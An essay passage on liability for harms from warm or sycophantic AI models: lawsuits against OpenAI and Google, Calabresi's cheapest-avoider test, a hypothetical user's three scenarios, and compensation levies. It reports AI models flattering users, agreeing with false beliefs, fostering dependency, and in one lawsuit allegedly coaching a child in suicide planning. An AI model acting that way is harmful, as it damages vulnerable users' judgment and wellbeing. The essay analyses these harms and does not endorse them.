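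*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false promises of safety, but they also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the private plaintiffs, announced that one of its new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general sued in November for $2 billion over a school shooting in British Columbia.

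Some of the people harmed never used the assistant, and a user who chooses a setting can't accept its risks on their behalf. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

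Users do not always choose the assistant themselves. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's claim that Gemini, on a laptop issued by their 13-year-old daughter's school, coached her in planning suicide. A school that chooses an assistant for its pupils takes on some of the responsibility that adults would bear when choosing their own.

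None of these cases depends on a warmth setting that the user had chosen. The conversations in the early cases took place before ChatGPT had one. No jury appears to have reached a verdict against a chatbot company over this kind of harm. The closest verdicts came in March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts suggest that American juries will hold a company responsible for a product that people use voluntarily, at least when the users are children.

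### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different way to allocate accident losses in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). His aim was to minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do so. In a later article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked who is in the best position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

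Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people set an assistant's warmth to More, and that its resulting tendency to agree with false beliefs causes 1,000 errors a year, each costing £2,000. The provider could prevent 700 of them by testing and correcting every release. Users could prevent 900 by checking every important answer elsewhere, which would take each user an hour a year, worth £10.

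| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | £0.4 million | £1.4 million | £1.0 million |
| Users | £10 million | £1.8 million | −£8.2 million |

The provider should bear this loss even though users could prevent more of it, because a million people would have to check their answers to catch 900 mistakes.

Late-night conversations seem like the opposite case only if Elena is able to decide to close the app. If she is, closing it is easier than having the provider monitor a million people's evenings and interrupt thousands who were happy. But the phone-limit experiment suggests that people often can't make that decision, and that many of them know it. Once Elena has asked for a lock, the easiest precaution left is for the provider to make sure it works.

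Calabresi's test has a weakness as a theory of blame, since it could make a careful company pay for a user's recklessness simply because the company has better software. It is still useful here because, under the test, the user's choice of setting doesn't by itself settle who is responsible. It also gives the provider a reason to collect the information that everyone else lacks.

### Elena's summer in three versions

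Suppose there are three versions of Elena's case. She suffers the same depression and loses the same £9,000 in each, but ends up with the warm assistant for a different reason. In the first, she never opens the menu, and the default is fairly warm. In the second, she chooses More after reading a notice that some people become more attached to a warmer assistant even as they enjoy it less. In the third, the lock fails.

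| Version | Elena's best argument | The provider's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged default | She decided nothing, and only the provider could measure what its default did to people | Most people do well with it, and any default will suit somebody badly |
| More, after a warning | The notice didn't say how likely the harm was, and she read it at one in the morning | An informed adult took a modest risk that she could undo in seconds |
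| Failed lock | The provider promised to hold her to her own decision and didn't | She would have opened a rival app, and she kept talking for months without reporting the fault |

In the first version, the provider is mostly responsible for the tone, since it chose the default and could change it overnight. Elena still decided to talk every night, but she had no warning that this was risky. The provider's blame depends on what it knew. If it knew from its own records that the default was linked to depression and did nothing, she would have a strong moral complaint. If it had tested the default carefully and found no harm, she may simply have been unlucky.

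She would probably lose in court either way, because of causation. In the four-week trial, roughly 25% of people with a friendly assistant and 21% of those with a distant one came to want it more while liking it less. For a person with a friendly assistant who showed this pattern, the chance that the friendliness made the difference is about

(25 − 21) / 25 = 0.16

A court normally requires a probability above 50% that the assistant's friendliness caused the harm, and on these figures a claimant reaches that only if the friendliness more than doubles the risk. If 25 such people sued, each with a probability of 16%, all would lose, even though the friendliness had harmed about four of them. The probability for Elena's depression could be higher or lower. Evidence about her in particular would help, such as messages showing that she began cancelling plans in the week an update made the default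 warmer.

In the second version, Elena bears more of the responsibility because she knew the main risk, wanted the setting and could have changed it at any time. She did nothing wrong by taking a reasonable chance during a painful separation, even though it turned out badly, but it doesn't follow that the provider should pay.

However, the provider's defence covers only the risks it warned her about. If the assistant also encouraged her to drop her clients because it had become more agreeable, she never accepted that risk, just as the boxer never accepted the risk of the ring collapsing. The same is true if the provider made More much warmer in July without telling her. If a judge found the July change careless and held the provider 25% responsible, she would recover £2,250 and bear the other £6,750 herself.

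Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can't use its terms to escape liability for injuring a consumer through negligence. Agreeing to such a term doesn't by itself mean that the consumer accepted the risk. A provider that wants to rely on Elena's choice has to warn her truthfully about the danger when she is likely to read the warning.

The third version most resembles Calvert's case. Elena asked for protection, the provider agreed, and she gave up nothing that she wanted to keep at the time. Her autonomy, which was the provider's best argument in the second version, now counts against the provider. Her failure to report the fault might reduce her damages a little, but she had said that she might not manage to notice when the assistant was too pleasant and act on it.

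The provider could still argue, as William Hill did successfully, that the user would have come to the same harm elsewhere. This is a strong defence, since a rival app takes a minute to download. Elena's best answer is that people often become attached to a particular assistant, whereas one bookmaker's odds are much like another's. Many of the people who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 campaigned to get it back, although other friendly chatbots were available. So Elena might well not have switched. Nobody has measured how many users would switch when a lock is on, but the randomised trial of locks suggested earlier could. If 40% of people like her stayed away from other warm assistants when the lock worked, she would probably lose, but at 60% she could recover full damages, because English courts don't normally award partial damages for a lost chance of avoiding an injury.

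That cliff edge is a poor way to enforce a promise. If the provider can usually defeat a claim by arguing that the user would have gone to a competitor, it has little financial reason to make the lock work. It could instead promise a fixed payment, perhaps £200 for every month in which a lock fails, regardless of what the user would otherwise have done. Airlines in Britain already owe passengers fixed sums for many long delays, whatever the passengers lost. Elena would get £1,000 for five months, which is far less than she lost, but she could claim it without a psychiatrist and a barrister.

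### Paying without proving fault

Courts struggle with harm that is real across a large group but can't be proved in any one person, as with the four people among the 25. One alternative is to charge the whole industry. Britain has done this with gambling companies since April 2025, when a statutory levy replaced voluntary donations. Most online companies pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%. The government expected the levy to raise around £100 million a year. Half is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research.

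The levy funds clinics without anyone having to show that a particular company harmed a particular gambler. It doesn't compensate gamblers for their losses, though, and companies that pay it can still be sued.

A levy of 0.1% on an assistant provider with £1 billion of British revenue would raise £1 million, enough for about 670 courses of therapy like Elena's at £1,500 each. The NHS would treat her even without a levy, so in her case the levy would only shift the cost from the taxpayer to the industry.

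A serious drawback of a flat levy is that a company that makes its assistant safer pays as much as one that doesn't. A lower rate for companies whose users become less dependent would reward safer designs, but it would tempt companies to choose measurements that make them look good. Companies would probably also pass some of the cost on to users, so people who use an assistant only for spreadsheets would help pay for harm they had no part in.

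Evidence of harm from warmth is still much weaker than evidence of harm from gambling, so Britain could reasonably start with a small levy for research alone. The levy would pay for long, independent trials of warmth settings, and the government could add money for treatment if the trials showed that people needed it.

Other schemes pay individuals. The United States taxes most routine vaccines at 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, and uses the money to compensate people injured by vaccines. Claimants don't have to prove fault. For certain injuries that appear within a set time after the dose, they don't have to prove causation either. The causation rule would be hard to copy for assistants, because depression has many causes and doesn't appear at a predictable time after someone selects More.

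New Zealand's accident scheme also pays without proof of fault, and in return it largely bars people from suing over the injuries it covers. It excludes most psychological harm that develops gradually without a physical injury, so Elena would probably get nothing for her depression there. A levy, a vaccine-style fund and New Zealand's scheme would all fail to cover her sister's lost wages.
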